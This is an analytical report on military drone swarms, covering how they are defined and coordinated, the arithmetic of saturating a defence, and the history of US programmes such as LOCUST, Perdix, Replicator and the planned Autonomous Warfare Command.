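# Drone-swarm programmes in the United States, China, Israel and Turkey, and the risk of an arms race

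## What is a drone swarm, and why do armed forces want one?

A drone swarm is a group of drones that exchange information and adjust to one another's actions while carrying out a shared task. A drone, or uncrewed aerial vehicle (UAV), is an aircraft with no crew on board. One person or a small team gives the swarm its task, and software determines where each drone flies. The United States, China, Israel and Turkey all have programmes to build swarms for war. At least eleven states had announced military research on swarming robots by 2021, according to *The More-than-Human Biopolitics of Swarming*.

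Much of the attraction is cost. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, describes how European militaries spent decades buying quality over quantity, until weapons became so expensive that most of these forces could afford only a few of each. Simple drones would let them field large numbers again. Crews are expensive too. Keeping a single Predator, a large US drone, in the air for 24 hours can take up to 168 people, which Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *Swarm Robotics*, contrast with the hope that one person could run a whole swarm. A swarm can also search a wide area in parallel, or carry on after losing some of its drones. Jensen (2026), in *The Art of Swarming*, argues that swarms can even make attacks viable again at a time when cheap sensors and long-range weapons make it deadly to mass troops, provided that the attacker has a clear concept for using the swarms.

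In 2019 Verbruggen thought operational military swarms were still a few decades away, but Fink and Westlake (2026) write in *NATO Drones* that Ukraine already uses them. Progress explains some of the difference, though loose use of the word "swarm" may also explain some of it.

### What counts as a swarm

Whether a group of drones counts as a swarm depends on whether they respond to each other, much more than on their number. Some experts accept two drones as a swarm and others require at least 40, while GAO's *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), a briefing from the audit office of the US Congress, sets the minimum at three.

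Drones in a typical light show do not coordinate with each other. Intel flew 1,218 drones at the 2018 Winter Olympics, and an external computer commanded every one of them. If one had dropped out, the others would not have adjusted on their own to fill the gap. GAO lists preprogrammed flight among the ways to control a swarm, but under the definition used here, a choreographed display is not a swarm. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli note that an observer who does not know the algorithms will struggle to distinguish a swarm from a large group of machines that operate independently, so a video alone may not be enough to identify one.

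A mass attack, in which many drones are launched together but do not coordinate in flight, fails the same test. In June 2025 Iran sent more than 100 drones some 1,700 kilometres towards Israel, including the Shahed-136. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* explains that the crew loads this drone's route before launch and generally cannot change it afterwards. Some of the Shaheds that Russia fires at Ukraine reportedly carry communication equipment. Verbruggen calls such attacks "proto-swarms". *Drone Swarms* (2026), from the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, criticises the routine use of "swarm" for large Shahed attacks and lists the word among the most overused of the war.

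Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of 1 June 2025 was a mass attack by unusually capable drones rather than a swarm. The 117 quadcopters were launched from trucks parked near Russian air bases. Remote pilots flew them, and onboard software trained on pictures of bombers could take over the final attack. Scientific American treats the operation as the point where a swarm becomes more than a mass launch, but its account does not describe the drones exchanging information with each other. Four bombs that the US Air Force tested in 2021 came closer to a swarm than Spiderweb did, because they were dropped together and communicated to determine which bomb would hit which target.

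### How the drones coordinate

Suppose a commander sends twenty drones to find and strike six missile launchers. The work has to be divided among the drones, and the main swarm designs differ in where that happens.

Under central control, one computer, on the ground or in one of the aircraft, gathers reports from all twenty drones and sends each its orders. This makes the group's behaviour comparatively easy to plan, but it also gives the enemy a single target. If jamming cuts the links to the computer, the drones receive no new orders, and if a missile destroys it, the whole group may be useless. Designers can reduce this risk by setting the order in which surviving drones take over, for example by lowest tail number, but this works only if the replacement carries the necessary equipment.

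A second design uses leaders and followers. The commander sends orders to four lead drones, each of which directs four others. If one leader is shot down, the group loses at most that leader and its four followers. Orders take longer to arrive because they pass through the lead drones, and the delay grows with the size of the group. One expert whom Ekelhof and Persi Paoli interviewed thought the design suited small groups best.

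Decentralised designs have no leader. The drones can instead divide up targets by auction. Each drone scores how well placed it is to attack each launcher, given its distance, fuel and payload, and broadcasts that score as a bid. The drone with the best score takes the launcher, and the rest bid on the remaining launchers. If a defender shoots down the winner, the surviving drones bid on its launcher again. The group has no single point of failure and needs less contact with its operator, but the drones still need radio contact with each other. If a defender jams it, two drones may attack the same launcher while another goes untouched.

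Some drones can coordinate without exchanging messages. In 1987 the computer scientist Craig Reynolds simulated convincing flocks using three rules: stay near the others, don't bump into them, and match their speed. Drones that follow such rules by watching their neighbours emit few signals that an enemy could jam. But even designers who know every rule may be unable to predict what the group will do, which is a drawback in a weapon. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli find this trade-off in all the designs. Central control is predictable but fragile, while more resilient arrangements are generally harder to predict or steer. A real swarm will probably combine designs, for example by using an auction to assign targets and a leader to choose the route.

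*Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough measure of how much communication links matter, based on a simulation of 4 to 20 underwater vehicles searching a stretch of seabed. Each vehicle sweeps its own strip, and some are lost at random, along with whatever they have found. In one version, neighbours share data when their paths meet, and the survivors rearrange the search after a loss. In the other, the vehicles share nothing. Clark and colleagues ran each setting 10,000 times and compared the results by "effective size", the number of vehicles adjusted for speed, sensor range, loss rate and the area to cover. To search 20 per cent of the area, the group that shared nothing needed about three times the effective size of the communicating group. To search 80 per cent, it needed roughly ten times. The model somewhat overstates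 the benefit of communication because it assumes that the whole group learns of a loss instantly.

### How much a person decides

A sizeable swarm cannot have a pilot steering each drone, so all the practical options use one-to-many control, in which one person assigns tasks to the group without steering individual drones.

Under the tightest form of human control, a person approves each strike. In CODE, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, the drones sent recommended actions to a supervisor, who could approve them, reject them or ask for more data. Under a looser form, a person chooses the target and authorises the group to attack it, while software picks the drone with the best position and payload. Under a still looser form, the person sets only a goal and some limits, such as an area and a time. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that planners asked for a flight plan for each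 drone in a US test of 103 small Perdix aircraft. No such plans existed because the drones worked out their paths in flight, so the planners had to learn to reserve a box of airspace instead.

A swarm sent to find and destroy targets that no person approves is an autonomous weapon system. The Pentagon uses that term for a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator could override it. In 2026 the expert group under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed on a similar definition for lethal systems, adding that the system must be capable of engaging a target in a way that causes loss of life. Lundgren and Wood (2026) argue in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that both definitions are too broad, because the first includes landmines and the second could include a weapon designed only to destroy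 objects, if debris from its targets can fall on people. Autonomy in this sense doesn't require swarming, since landmines don't coordinate with each other, and a swarm can lack it, for example if its drones only carry cameras.

Jamming pushes armed forces to give drones more autonomy. If a person must approve each strike, the drone needs a working radio link at the moment of the strike, which is often when it is farthest from its operator and closest to the enemy's jammers. If the link fails, the drone can turn back, circle or go on alone, and its operators have to choose which before launch. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine chose to let its drones go on alone. Where the signal lagged or dropped out, onboard software matched the camera picture to a stored target and completed the attack. A commander can still order drones to abort when they lose contact, but then the enemy can stop the attack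 by jamming alone.

Time pressure has the same effect. If twenty drones reach their targets within one minute, a supervisor has three seconds for each approval. Verbruggen notes that supervising machines is less tiring than steering them, but it is also boring, and a supervisor who suddenly has to step in needs time to work out what is going on.

### Lanchester's square law

The classic argument for numbers comes from Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who wrote during the First World War, and an article in PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's armed forces, invokes it too. Let A and B be the numbers of surviving units on two sides. Let *a* be the rate at which one A unit destroys B units, and *b* the rate at which one B unit destroys A units. Then

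dA/dt = −*b*B

dB/dt = −*a*A

Each side loses units in proportion to the number of enemies shooting at it. Dividing the first equation by the second and integrating gives

*a*(A₀² − A²) = *b*(B₀² − B²)

where A₀ and B₀ are the starting numbers. A side's fighting strength is therefore its quality per unit times the *square* of its size.

If 100 units fight 60 of equal quality until the smaller side has none left, the larger side has √(100² − 60²) = 80 survivors. It has lost 20 units and destroyed 60. A side with half as many units as its opponent needs each one to be four times as good for an even fight, because its number squared is a quarter as large.

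Under the law, a force also does better if it arrives together. If the 100 fight 120 equal enemies in two groups of 60, one after the other, they beat the first group with 80 left and the second with about 53 left. If all 120 enemies had come at once, they would have won with about 66 survivors.

All this rests on the strong assumption that every unit can reach every enemy, shifts its fire at once to a surviving target, and keeps firing at a constant rate until it is destroyed. It also assumes that neither side runs out of ammunition, retreats or brings up reserves.

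Many of these drones break the third assumption by design. A loitering munition, which waits over an area and then destroys itself by striking a target, can strike only once. The law squares numbers because survivors keep shooting, so an early lead compounds. One-way drones do not survive their strikes, so their lead does not compound. If 100 of them attack 60 targets and every strike succeeds, 40 drones remain, whereas the square law would have left 80. The number of targets they can destroy is the number of drones times the chance that each gets through and hits, so it rises in direct proportion to the size of the force. A force half the size therefore needs drones twice as likely to get through and hit, and it soon reaches a limit, because 50 single-warhead drones cannot destroy 60 separate targets, however good they are.

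### Saturating a defence

For an attack on a defended target, a better argument for using many drones is that the defender can fire only a limited number of shots. A gun with a range of 5 kilometres would have 100 seconds to fire at drones approaching at 50 metres a second. If each shot takes five seconds, the gun gets 20 shots, and we can assume that each has an 80 per cent chance of bringing down its target.

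| Drones arriving together | What the gun can do | Expected number that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Two shots at each | 0.4 |
| 20 | One shot at each | 4 |
| 40 | One shot at half of them | 24 |
| 60 | One shot at a third of them | 44 |

The defence copes fairly well with up to 20 drones arriving together, but every drone beyond that gets through. Timing matters as much as the total. If 40 drones arrive together, at least 20 get through, but if they come in four waves of ten, each arriving after the gun has dealt with the previous one, fewer than two should survive.

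A force can do all of this without a swarm. It can time a mass attack from the ground, and Shaheds at $20,000 to $50,000 each are cheap enough to use up a defender's interceptors, whatever those cost. Coordination helps after launch, because drones that can communicate can regroup to arrive together after a delay, or take over the targets of drones that have been shot down. It also wastes fewer drones. If 100 drones each pick one of 60 targets at random, they will on average leave about 11 targets untouched and hit others several times. Sharing out the targets covers all 60 and leaves 40 drones spare.

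### Swarm against swarm

In April 2017, students from the US Army, Navy and Air Force academies flew drone swarms against each other for three days at Camp Roberts in California, according to DARPA's *Service Academies Swarm Challenge Pushes the Boundaries of Autonomous Swarm Capabilities* (2017). Two teams at a time competed inside a 500-metre cube of airspace. Each could fly up to 25 drones, a mix of fixed-wing aircraft and quadcopters, in each of two 30-minute rounds. Teams scored by hitting opposing drones with simulated weapons, by landing a drone on the other team's inflatable flag, and by launching drones quickly and keeping them in the air. Before the event, no team had flown more than four aircraft at once.

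The Air Force beat the Army 58–30 with 20 drones a side, largely because it got its swarm into the air faster. The Navy then beat the Army 70–37 with 20 drones to the Army's 25. In the final, the Navy beat the Air Force 86–81, with each side flying 25 drones and keeping five more circling in reserve. Three matches between student teams prove little about tactics, but the second shows that a larger swarm can lose.

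In one tactic, called Greedy Shooter, each drone goes after the nearest enemy. This needs no cooperation, so several drones may chase the same opponent. Georgia Tech, whose engineers built the aircraft, reports a 50 per cent success rate in simulation in *Student Teams Compete in Service Academies Swarm Challenge*. In the alternative tactic, the drones negotiate over which of them takes each target. Georgia Tech gives no success rate for this method, but its engineers also found that a traditional pair of wingmen had advantages over more complicated algorithms.

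Clark and colleagues, most of them at the US Naval Postgraduate School, examine both ideas. They report that assigning targets across the whole swarm improved performance in the Challenge, but do not say by how much. They then simulate the two methods in different battles, without comparing them directly.

In the nearest-enemy battle, attackers fly at a valuable target, defenders come out to meet them, and every drone shoots at the closest enemy. With 40 identically armed drones a side, the attackers won because their software steered them around the defenders, who made no attempt to dodge. Across many combinations of numbers, weapon range and rate of fire, the defenders needed about twice the attackers' "effective" number to stop them all. That effective number rose in direct proportion to the count of attackers, but only as roughly the 0.6 power of the ratio between the two sides' rates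 of fire, fairly close to the 0.5 power in Lanchester's square law. A defender with half the drones would have to fire about 3.2 times as fast to compensate, compared with four times under the square law. Range had a less gradual effect, and below a certain weapon range the attacking swarm became in effect 10 to 100 times larger.

The second battle uses the Challenge's swarm-wide targeting. Attackers scatter across a 90-degree fan at random speeds, and groups of 24, 32 or 48 defenders chase them. At every step, the software assigns the closest defender to the attacker that has travelled farthest, then the closest free defender to the next farthest attacker, and so on. Each defender heads for the point where it should meet its target. The score is the average time the defenders take to catch all the attackers, over ten runs.

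Up to a threshold, doubling the number of attackers adds just under a fifth to the time the defenders need. Past it, the time rises in proportion to the number of attackers. The threshold grows as the 3/2 power of the number of defenders, so twice as many defenders can handle about 2.8 times as many attackers before reaching it. When Clark and colleagues replaced the rule with a program that searched for the best paths, five defenders did a job that had taken ten. The researchers call those results preliminary and warn that the calculation may be too slow for a real fight.

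The attackers in this second battle never shoot back, and any that comes within range is destroyed at once. The targeting rule also needs perfect communication among the defenders, or perfect knowledge of where everyone is. Clark and colleagues leave lost messages, delays and limited bandwidth to later work. In the 2017 final, 60 aircraft pushed the experimental network to its limits, and both teams had trouble getting new commands through.

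## What was the US Navy's LOCUST programme, and what became of it?

The Low-Cost UAV Swarming Technology programme, or LOCUST, was a US Navy research project to launch dozens of small, cheap drones in quick succession and have them operate as a group. The Office of Naval Research, which runs the Navy's science programmes, announced the first flights in April 2015 and launched 33 drones from a ship the following year. There is no public evidence that the Navy ever put a LOCUST swarm into service. The US Army bought later versions of the Coyote, the drone used in the tests, to shoot down other drones.

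The LOCUST Laser Weapon System, made by the US company AeroVironment, is an unrelated weapon that uses a laser to bring down drones. The Navy tested it aboard the aircraft carrier USS George H.W. Bush in October 2025, according to SOFX's *Navy Discloses Six-Month-Old Carrier Laser Test* (2026), so recent news about "LOCUST" may well be about the laser.

### The Coyote and the case for it

The Coyote used in the tests was about 90 centimetres long and weighed 5.4 to 6.4 kilograms. Defense One's *Day of the LOCUST* gives the manufacturer's figures for its cruising speed, 111 km/h, and its dash speed, 157 km/h. Fox News' *Drone Swarms Join the Navy* puts its endurance at about 90 minutes, enough to cruise roughly 165 kilometres one way. Its designers built the drone to fit the containers from which patrol aircraft drop sonobuoys, floating sensors that listen for submarines. When an aircraft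 drops a Coyote, a parachute slows its fall, the wings unfold and an electric motor starts. US weather researchers had already flown Coyotes into a hurricane in 2014.

LOCUST added a tube launcher that could fire many drones in quick succession, and software that let them share information in flight to keep their relative positions and change formation. The programme manager, Lee Mastroianni, told Hodge Seck (*Navy to Demo Swarming Drones at Sea in July*, 2016) that the drones flew themselves while an operator watched and could step in.

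Each Coyote drone cost $15,000, and officials hoped to get that down to $10,000 or less, so the Navy could afford to lose some. The Office of Naval Research's press release *LOCUST* (2015) adds that even hundreds of small drones cost less than one tactical aircraft. That is true, since 300 Coyotes would have cost $4.5 million and a new fighter costs tens of millions. But the drones can't do the same work as a fighter. An early Coyote carried about 0.9 kilograms, so a thousand of them, for $15 million, could together carry about the weight of one 2,000-pound bomb. Something would also have to carry them to within range of the target. The cost argument is stronger for jobs that need little payload, such as scouting, jamming radios or drawing enemy fire, all of which the Navy had in mind.

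### From nine drones to 33

The first demonstrations took place at several sites in March 2015, according to Shephard Media's *ONR conducts swarming UAV demonstrations* (2015). The researchers launched Coyotes in one, and in another nine drones synchronised their flight and held formation without anyone steering them. The Navy described these as separate demonstrations, so the nine drones may not have come from the launcher.

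Mastroianni planned to fly 20 drones that May, then launch 30 in under a minute in 2016 from an experimental ship called Sea Fighter. Defense Daily's *ONR to Launch UAV Swarm From Ship* explains that speed mattered because the drones could not fly for long, and the first would use up its battery while the rest took off.

In June 2016 the team rehearsed on land at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Vice Admiral Rick Breckenridge said that 31 Coyotes launched from their tubes in about 40 seconds and then flew in a series of formations. FlightGlobal put the number at 30, of which 25 had flown before.

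In October 2016 Rear Admiral Mathias Winter, the chief of naval research, told a conference that 33 Coyote drones had recently taken off from the ship Sea Fighter in the Gulf of Mexico in less than three minutes. He said the drones could form up, break off, "engage", return and land on shore, according to Defense Daily's *ONR to Integrate Payloads on Swarming UAVs*.

*Advanced Combat Systems Tech* (2019), a U.S. Navy budget document, later gave a faster time of 40 seconds to launch 33 drones. Both figures could be right, because 40 seconds is less than three minutes, but the shorter time probably comes from the Yuma rehearsal. The difference has little practical importance, because in a three-minute launch the first drone would have had to circle for about 3 per cent of its endurance while the others caught up.

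The demonstration showed that a ship could launch a large group of drones quickly, and that they could fly together without a pilot for each. It is much weaker evidence that they could fight. "Engage" probably meant little more than flying at a target, since the Navy did not plan to start fitting payloads to the swarm until the following spring or summer. Winter mentioned no jamming and no attempt to shoot the drones down. The Navy also gave no figures for how well the drones coordinated or how they responded to losses, which would be the best test of whether they were a swarm or only a good formation.

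### The contracts that followed

After the ship launch, the Navy set harder goals for LOCUST. The U.S. Navy's *Innovative Naval Prototypes (INP) Adv Tech Dev* (2018) lists better collective behaviour, radio networks that are hard for an enemy to detect, and smaller, interchangeable payloads. The Navy planned to demonstrate LOCUST with surveillance and strike payloads in fiscal year 2018. That year it gave Raytheon, which had bought the Coyote's maker in 2015, a $29.7 million contract to develop the LOCUST prototype by January 2020, as AFCEA's *Raytheon Investigating Low Cost UAV Swarming Technology for the Navy* reports.

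*An Analysis of How the U.S. Government Can Effectively Tackle Supply Chain* (Warren, Jordan and Hauser, 2019), a student project on LOCUST at the Naval Postgraduate School, describes how the Navy imagined an attack on a fixed target. Satellites, aircraft or ground forces would locate the target, and the drones would launch and fly towards it. Relayed signals would then help them move to the best positions before they struck. The operator would set the mission on a phone, tablet or laptop. If the programme met its goal, the operator would not need to control the drones after take-off.

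Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this worked, because the Navy stopped publishing detailed plans for its prototypes from fiscal year 2019, citing information security. A later test came closer to the imagined attack when, in 2020, a Pentagon project on cheap cruise missiles launched several of the new Block 3 Coyotes within minutes. According to Defense Media Network, the Coyotes identified targets together, divided up the targets and synchronised their attacks while reacting to changing threats. This would count as a swarm under the definition used here, though the description comes from an account of the project's success, not an independent evaluation.

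In February 2021 Raytheon won another $32.9 million to launch Block 3 Coyotes from uncrewed boats and an uncrewed submarine. According to the contract notice reproduced by HigherGov, the work would draw on earlier prototypes and aim for an "operational launch capability". The War Zone's *Navy Contract Exposes Plans to Launch Swarms of Drones From Unmanned Boats* describes the push for rapid operational use as the most notable part of the deal. AviationPros' *Raytheon Wins $150M Navy Contract To Upgrade Combat Drones* reports a further contract from the Office of Naval Research, worth up to $146.7 million, for a new launch module, a fire-control system and flight tests by the end of 2024.

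The Navy kept funding the idea, but LOCUST itself stayed in research. HigherGov's *Innovative Naval Prototypes (INP) Applied Research*, a summary of the budget request for fiscal year 2025, still lists it among the Navy's applied research projects, nine years after the first flights. Coyote launchers have since appeared on several US destroyers, including an eight-cell model on USS Carl M. Levin in April 2026. Eight is far short of 33, though, and a photograph of a launcher can't show whether the drones inside would coordinate.

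### How the Coyote became an interceptor

In 2016, the year of the ship launch, Raytheon began working with the US Army on a Coyote that could destroy other drones. The first version was about the size of the Navy's drone and carried a 1.8-kilogram warhead that exploded near its target. A ground radar helped it find the enemy drone. Warren and colleagues note that the Army was buying the system to meet an urgent operational need and declared it ready for initial use in June 2019, after only 17 months of development.

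The next version, Block 2, had a jet engine and flew at more than 550 km/h, about five times the original's cruising speed. It was also much more expensive. *Army announces rapid acquisition authority contract for Coyote Interceptors* (Ames, 2024) reports a $75 million order for 600, or $125,000 each if the contract covered nothing else. That is about eight times the price of the drones in the LOCUST tests and at least two and a half times the price of a Shahed.

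The Army nevertheless planned to buy 6,700 Coyote interceptors between 2025 and 2029. In July 2026 Raytheon representatives said the Army was willing to disclose 600 successful intercepts during that year's war with Iran. The number comes from the manufacturer, but even a much lower one would mean the interceptor had been used far more than any US swarm.

The Navy had once used the Coyote to study how swarms could overwhelm defences, but Raytheon has also tested it as a defence against them. In 2021 the company announced that a Block 3 Coyote with a non-explosive payload had defeated a group of ten drones.

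Attackers and defenders can both use a drone that is small, quick to launch and cheap enough to lose, so research for one can help the other. But calling the interceptor a product of LOCUST's swarm research would overstate the link. A radar-guided interceptor can work without coordinating with other drones, so it needs little of the software that made LOCUST distinctive. The Coyote had also been flying since 2007, long before LOCUST, and the Army might have turned it into an interceptor even without the programme.

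### Perdix, CODE, Gremlins and OFFSET

Other parts of the Pentagon ran swarm experiments in the same years. In October 2016 three F/A-18 fighters dropped 103 Perdix drones over China Lake, California, from canisters that normally hold flares. The drones weighed 290 grams each and could fly for about 20 minutes. They shared decision-making without a lead drone and could adjust when drones joined or dropped out. The Pentagon called the test a success and hoped to make Perdix in batches of 1,000. A Chinese state company flew 119 drones together the following June. Perdix was built for surveillance and remained an experiment.

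DARPA's CODE programme dealt more directly with jamming. In trials in Arizona in 2018, up to six real drones worked with 24 simulated ones. DARPA reported that the drones could continue their mission when communications failed or satellite navigation was unavailable. The agency then handed the software to the Navy's aviation command, but no weapon in service is publicly linked to it.

Gremlins, also a DARPA programme, was meant to make drones reusable by catching them in mid-air. It aimed to have a C-130 transport plane recover four within half an hour. After several failed attempts, a C-130 caught one in October 2021. This tested the recovery equipment far more than swarming, and no weapon from the programme entered service.

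The fourth programme, OFFSET, developed tactics for swarms in cities. In one exercise, a swarm of 50 air and ground robots was supposed to isolate a building or other objective within two city blocks in 15 to 30 minutes. In the final trials, in 2021, one person directed 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones, according to Raytheon, whose team supplied the control system. That is an impressive number for one person to control, but OFFSET produced software and tactics, not a weapon the armed forces could buy.

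### Why so little reached service

This is partly because these programmes did not have to produce weapons. The U.S. Navy describes its Innovative Naval Prototypes as high-risk projects that typically last four to eight years and "do not necessarily lead to" procurement. They are supposed to prove that something is feasible. Another office then has to find the money, write the requirements and place an order.

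The Navy had planned to spend $3.5 million in fiscal year 2018 on trying LOCUST in realistic military missions, according to an earlier edition of the U.S. Navy's *Advanced Combat Systems Tech*. Congress then cut the budget line that contained this work from $61.4 million to $4.5 million, leaving LOCUST $13,000, less than the price of one Coyote. Development had separate funding and continued, and the allocation for trials recovered to about $2 million the next year. But the cut delayed the trials, the stage at which a promising prototype might have found a buyer.

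Warren and colleagues put more weight on manufacturing and on the different wishes of the Army, Navy and Air Force. They recommended a common basic drone that each service could adapt, along with backup suppliers, and had no doubt that LOCUST would grow into a major programme. They describe LOCUST as having reached low-rate production in one chapter, but as still a technology demonstration in another. The Navy's budget documents support the second description. Supply problems are therefore an unlikely reason for the delay, because the Navy had no finished swarm to mass-produce.

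The technology was also less mature than the demonstrations suggested. The specialists whom Warren and colleagues consulted in 2019 distinguished true swarming from "a fancy pre-programmed light show". They thought the main challenge was getting drones to divide tasks by auction while the weather, obstacles and enemy all changed at once. The 2016 ship launch tested very little of this.

The Coyote interceptor suggests that the Pentagon could move quickly when it had an urgent need and a willing buyer. But the interceptor was also easier to build, so its example doesn't show whether money or technology held the swarms back. It had to hit one target with help from a radar, while a swarm has to keep working together as the enemy jams its radios and shoots down its members. When the Pentagon launched its Replicator initiative in 2023, it started with a purchasing goal of thousands of drones within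 two years.

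## What is the United States building now?

Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator in August 2023. The programme was meant to field thousands of cheap drones by August 2025 and to teach the Pentagon to buy such weapons faster. Robertson (2025) explains in *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* that Hicks's main worry was that China could outbuild the United States in almost every kind of weapon. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the US commander in the Pacific, argued that a force can deny the sea and air to an enemy without controlling them, and that Ukraine had done this cheaply in the Black Sea.

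In January 2025 senior officials told Robertson that Replicator was on schedule. It then missed its August delivery goal, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge*. Even thousands of drones would have been few compared with the more than a million that Ukraine sent to its front-line units in 2025.

Defense One's *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*, an opinion article, gives several reasons for the failure. Some of the drones the Pentagon considered were unfinished or existed only on paper. Others had technical faults, cost too much or worked badly with existing command systems. Replicator also had no budget line of its own, so officials had to keep moving money from elsewhere. The article adds that Replicator failed to buy software that could command large, mixed swarms. The Pentagon did order prototypes of such software in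 2024, so the failure was in getting a finished product.

In late 2025 the Pentagon dissolved Replicator and moved its work into the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, calls DAWG a "pathfinder" that looks for good technology, tests it alongside the companies that make it and gives them immediate feedback. The Army, Navy and Air Force will run many of the programmes themselves. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* notes that officials have otherwise said little about DAWG's progress.

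### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

DAWG develops technology but does not command forces. In April 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the Pentagon would create a command for autonomous warfare under one of its combatant commands, the headquarters that direct forces from all the services. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee went further with a draft of the annual defence policy bill that would permit a separate combatant command led by a four-star officer. Staff said the idea came partly from Ukraine's drone service. Senator Tim Kaine, who supported the provision, stressed that it was "permissive, not mandatory", according to Defense One's *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (2026).

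Hegseth announced the full command on 30 September. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare it (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Owen West, on leave from heading the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, leads the team with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL. Their memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for initial operational capability, when the command could begin work.

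The memo also sets nearer deadlines, listed in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). By 4 December the team was to send guidance to the forces and direct the services on career fields for robotics specialists. It has until 31 December to discuss the command's legal powers with Congress, and until 7 January 2027 to give President Trump the Pentagon's choice of commander.

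Several of these steps depend on Congress. Vincent reports that a new combatant command needs legislation. The Pentagon also wants Congress to grant it powers, normally held by the services, to buy equipment and manage forces, and the Senate has to confirm a four-star commander. According to the memo, if no legislation comes, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". He could then hand over powers he already has, but not powers or money that Congress has withheld. The October target therefore looks achievable for a staffed headquarters, but much less certain for a command that buys its own drones.

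The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) reported its version of the policy bill on 16 June, and the House passed its own on 22 July, but Congress had not passed the bill by early December.

### Cheap drones in bulk

The Pentagon is buying tens of thousands of short-range attack drones, developing others that fly much farther, and paying for software to make groups of drones work together. Without that software, the drones could attack in large numbers but not as a swarm, however many the Pentagon bought.

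The Drone Dominance Program covers the short-range drones, most of them designed to destroy themselves on a target. In December 2025 the Army announced that $1 billion would pay for about 340,000 small drones over two years, or a little under $3,000 each (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) gives a lower target of more than 200,000 by 2027.

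Companies compete for the orders in contests called Gauntlets, in which military operators test the drones. The first, at Fort Benning in Georgia, led to orders for about 30,000 drones. At the second, in Colorado in the late summer of 2026, operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 models from 19 companies. All 11 models that they tested at long distance reached 15 kilometres, whereas only 24 per cent of the drones in the first contest had reached 10. This comparison may overstate the improvement, since the operators tested only some of the newer drones at that distance, but it still suggests quick progress.

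The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of the second contest. That would bring total orders to 90,000, less than half of the lower target. Two more main contests are due at roughly six-month intervals, along with a separate one for drones that drop bombs.

The published results cover range and flying, and don't show whether any of the drones can coordinate. The name of one winner, Swarm Defense Technologies, is not evidence that its drones can. Even without coordination, the drones could still saturate a defence in a mass attack.

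### Longer-range attack drones

The second Gauntlet's "deep strike" event covered 15 kilometres, a short distance even for artillery. The Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System, or LUCAS, is a one-way drone modelled on Iran's Shahed-136 and meant to fly hundreds of kilometres. The Pentagon has chosen the US company Shield AI to install its AI pilot software, Hivemind, in LUCAS.

The choice of Hivemind, an AI pilot, suggests that the Pentagon wants more from LUCAS than a cheap copy of the Shahed. But it isn't evidence that a group of LUCAS drones can yet divide up targets under jamming, because an AI pilot can also help a drone flying alone, for example by keeping it on course when it loses its radio link.

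In October 2026 Hegseth promised "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year", rising to millions later. He did not distinguish short-range drones from long-range ones, which differ greatly in cost and in the targets they can reach. A $3,000 drone can help an infantry company on the front line, but it would be of little use in the Pacific unless a ship or aircraft first carried it close to the target. The Navy's small Coyotes faced the same difficulty in LOCUST.

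### Software for the swarm

In 2024 the Defense Innovation Unit hired Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero to build prototype software for a project called Autonomous Collaborative Teaming. The unit wanted the software to coordinate "hundreds or thousands" of uncrewed vehicles automatically, in the air, at sea and on land, according to Defense One's *DIU orders software to drive massive drone swarms*. It also hired four companies, including the satellite firm Viasat, to keep drones in contact with each other despite jamming.

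The unit bought the software separately from the drones and wanted the government to own the underlying architecture. The government could then upgrade the software and install it in drones from different makers. Aditi Kumar, a deputy director of the unit, acknowledged that some drones might need new hardware to run it.

The tests reported at the time were much smaller than the intended swarms. Anduril said that Navy operators had used its Lattice software in a Pacific exercise to connect more than a dozen uncrewed systems and data feeds. It also said that a single soldier in an Army test had used Lattice to manage several aircraft that found and destroyed a surface-to-air missile site. The Army test is closer to what a swarm would do in war, but both accounts come from the manufacturer, and neither event involved hundreds of vehicles.

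In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, DAWG and the Navy offered up to $100 million in prizes for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator", software that would take a commander's orders by voice, text or touch and turn them into actions by a mixed fleet. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who then led DAWG, wanted commanders to describe the desired effects, limits, timing and priorities in plain language, without "clicking through menus or programming behaviors" (Defense Innovation Unit, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026).

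Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* gives one of the unit's own examples of an order: "Shadow that vessel at twenty kilometers and avoid radar exposure." To carry it out, the software would have to

1. turn the speech into text, and work out which ship the commander means by "that vessel";
2. treat the 20 kilometres as a distance to keep while the ship moves, and estimate where radars could detect the drones;
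3. pick vehicles with enough fuel and the right sensors, and send each its instructions in a form that its own software accepts;
4. keep track of the ship and the drones, change the plan if one drops out, and show the commander what is happening.

Recognising the words may well be the easiest part. Suppose the ship's radar can detect these drones at 30 kilometres and there is nothing to hide behind. The drones then can't stay at 20 kilometres and also avoid the radar. A human subordinate would probably ask which matters more. The software must also detect the conflict and ask, or it will make a tactical choice that the commander didn't know was needed.

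An Orchestrator would not necessarily produce a swarm, because it could give ten drones ten separate tasks, with none of them responding to the others. To act as a swarm, the drones would also need coordination software, either in the Orchestrator or on board. The voice interface and the coordination software can fail separately. Jamming may make the interface useless even if it interprets every order correctly, and drones that coordinate well may carry out an order that the interface misinterpreted.

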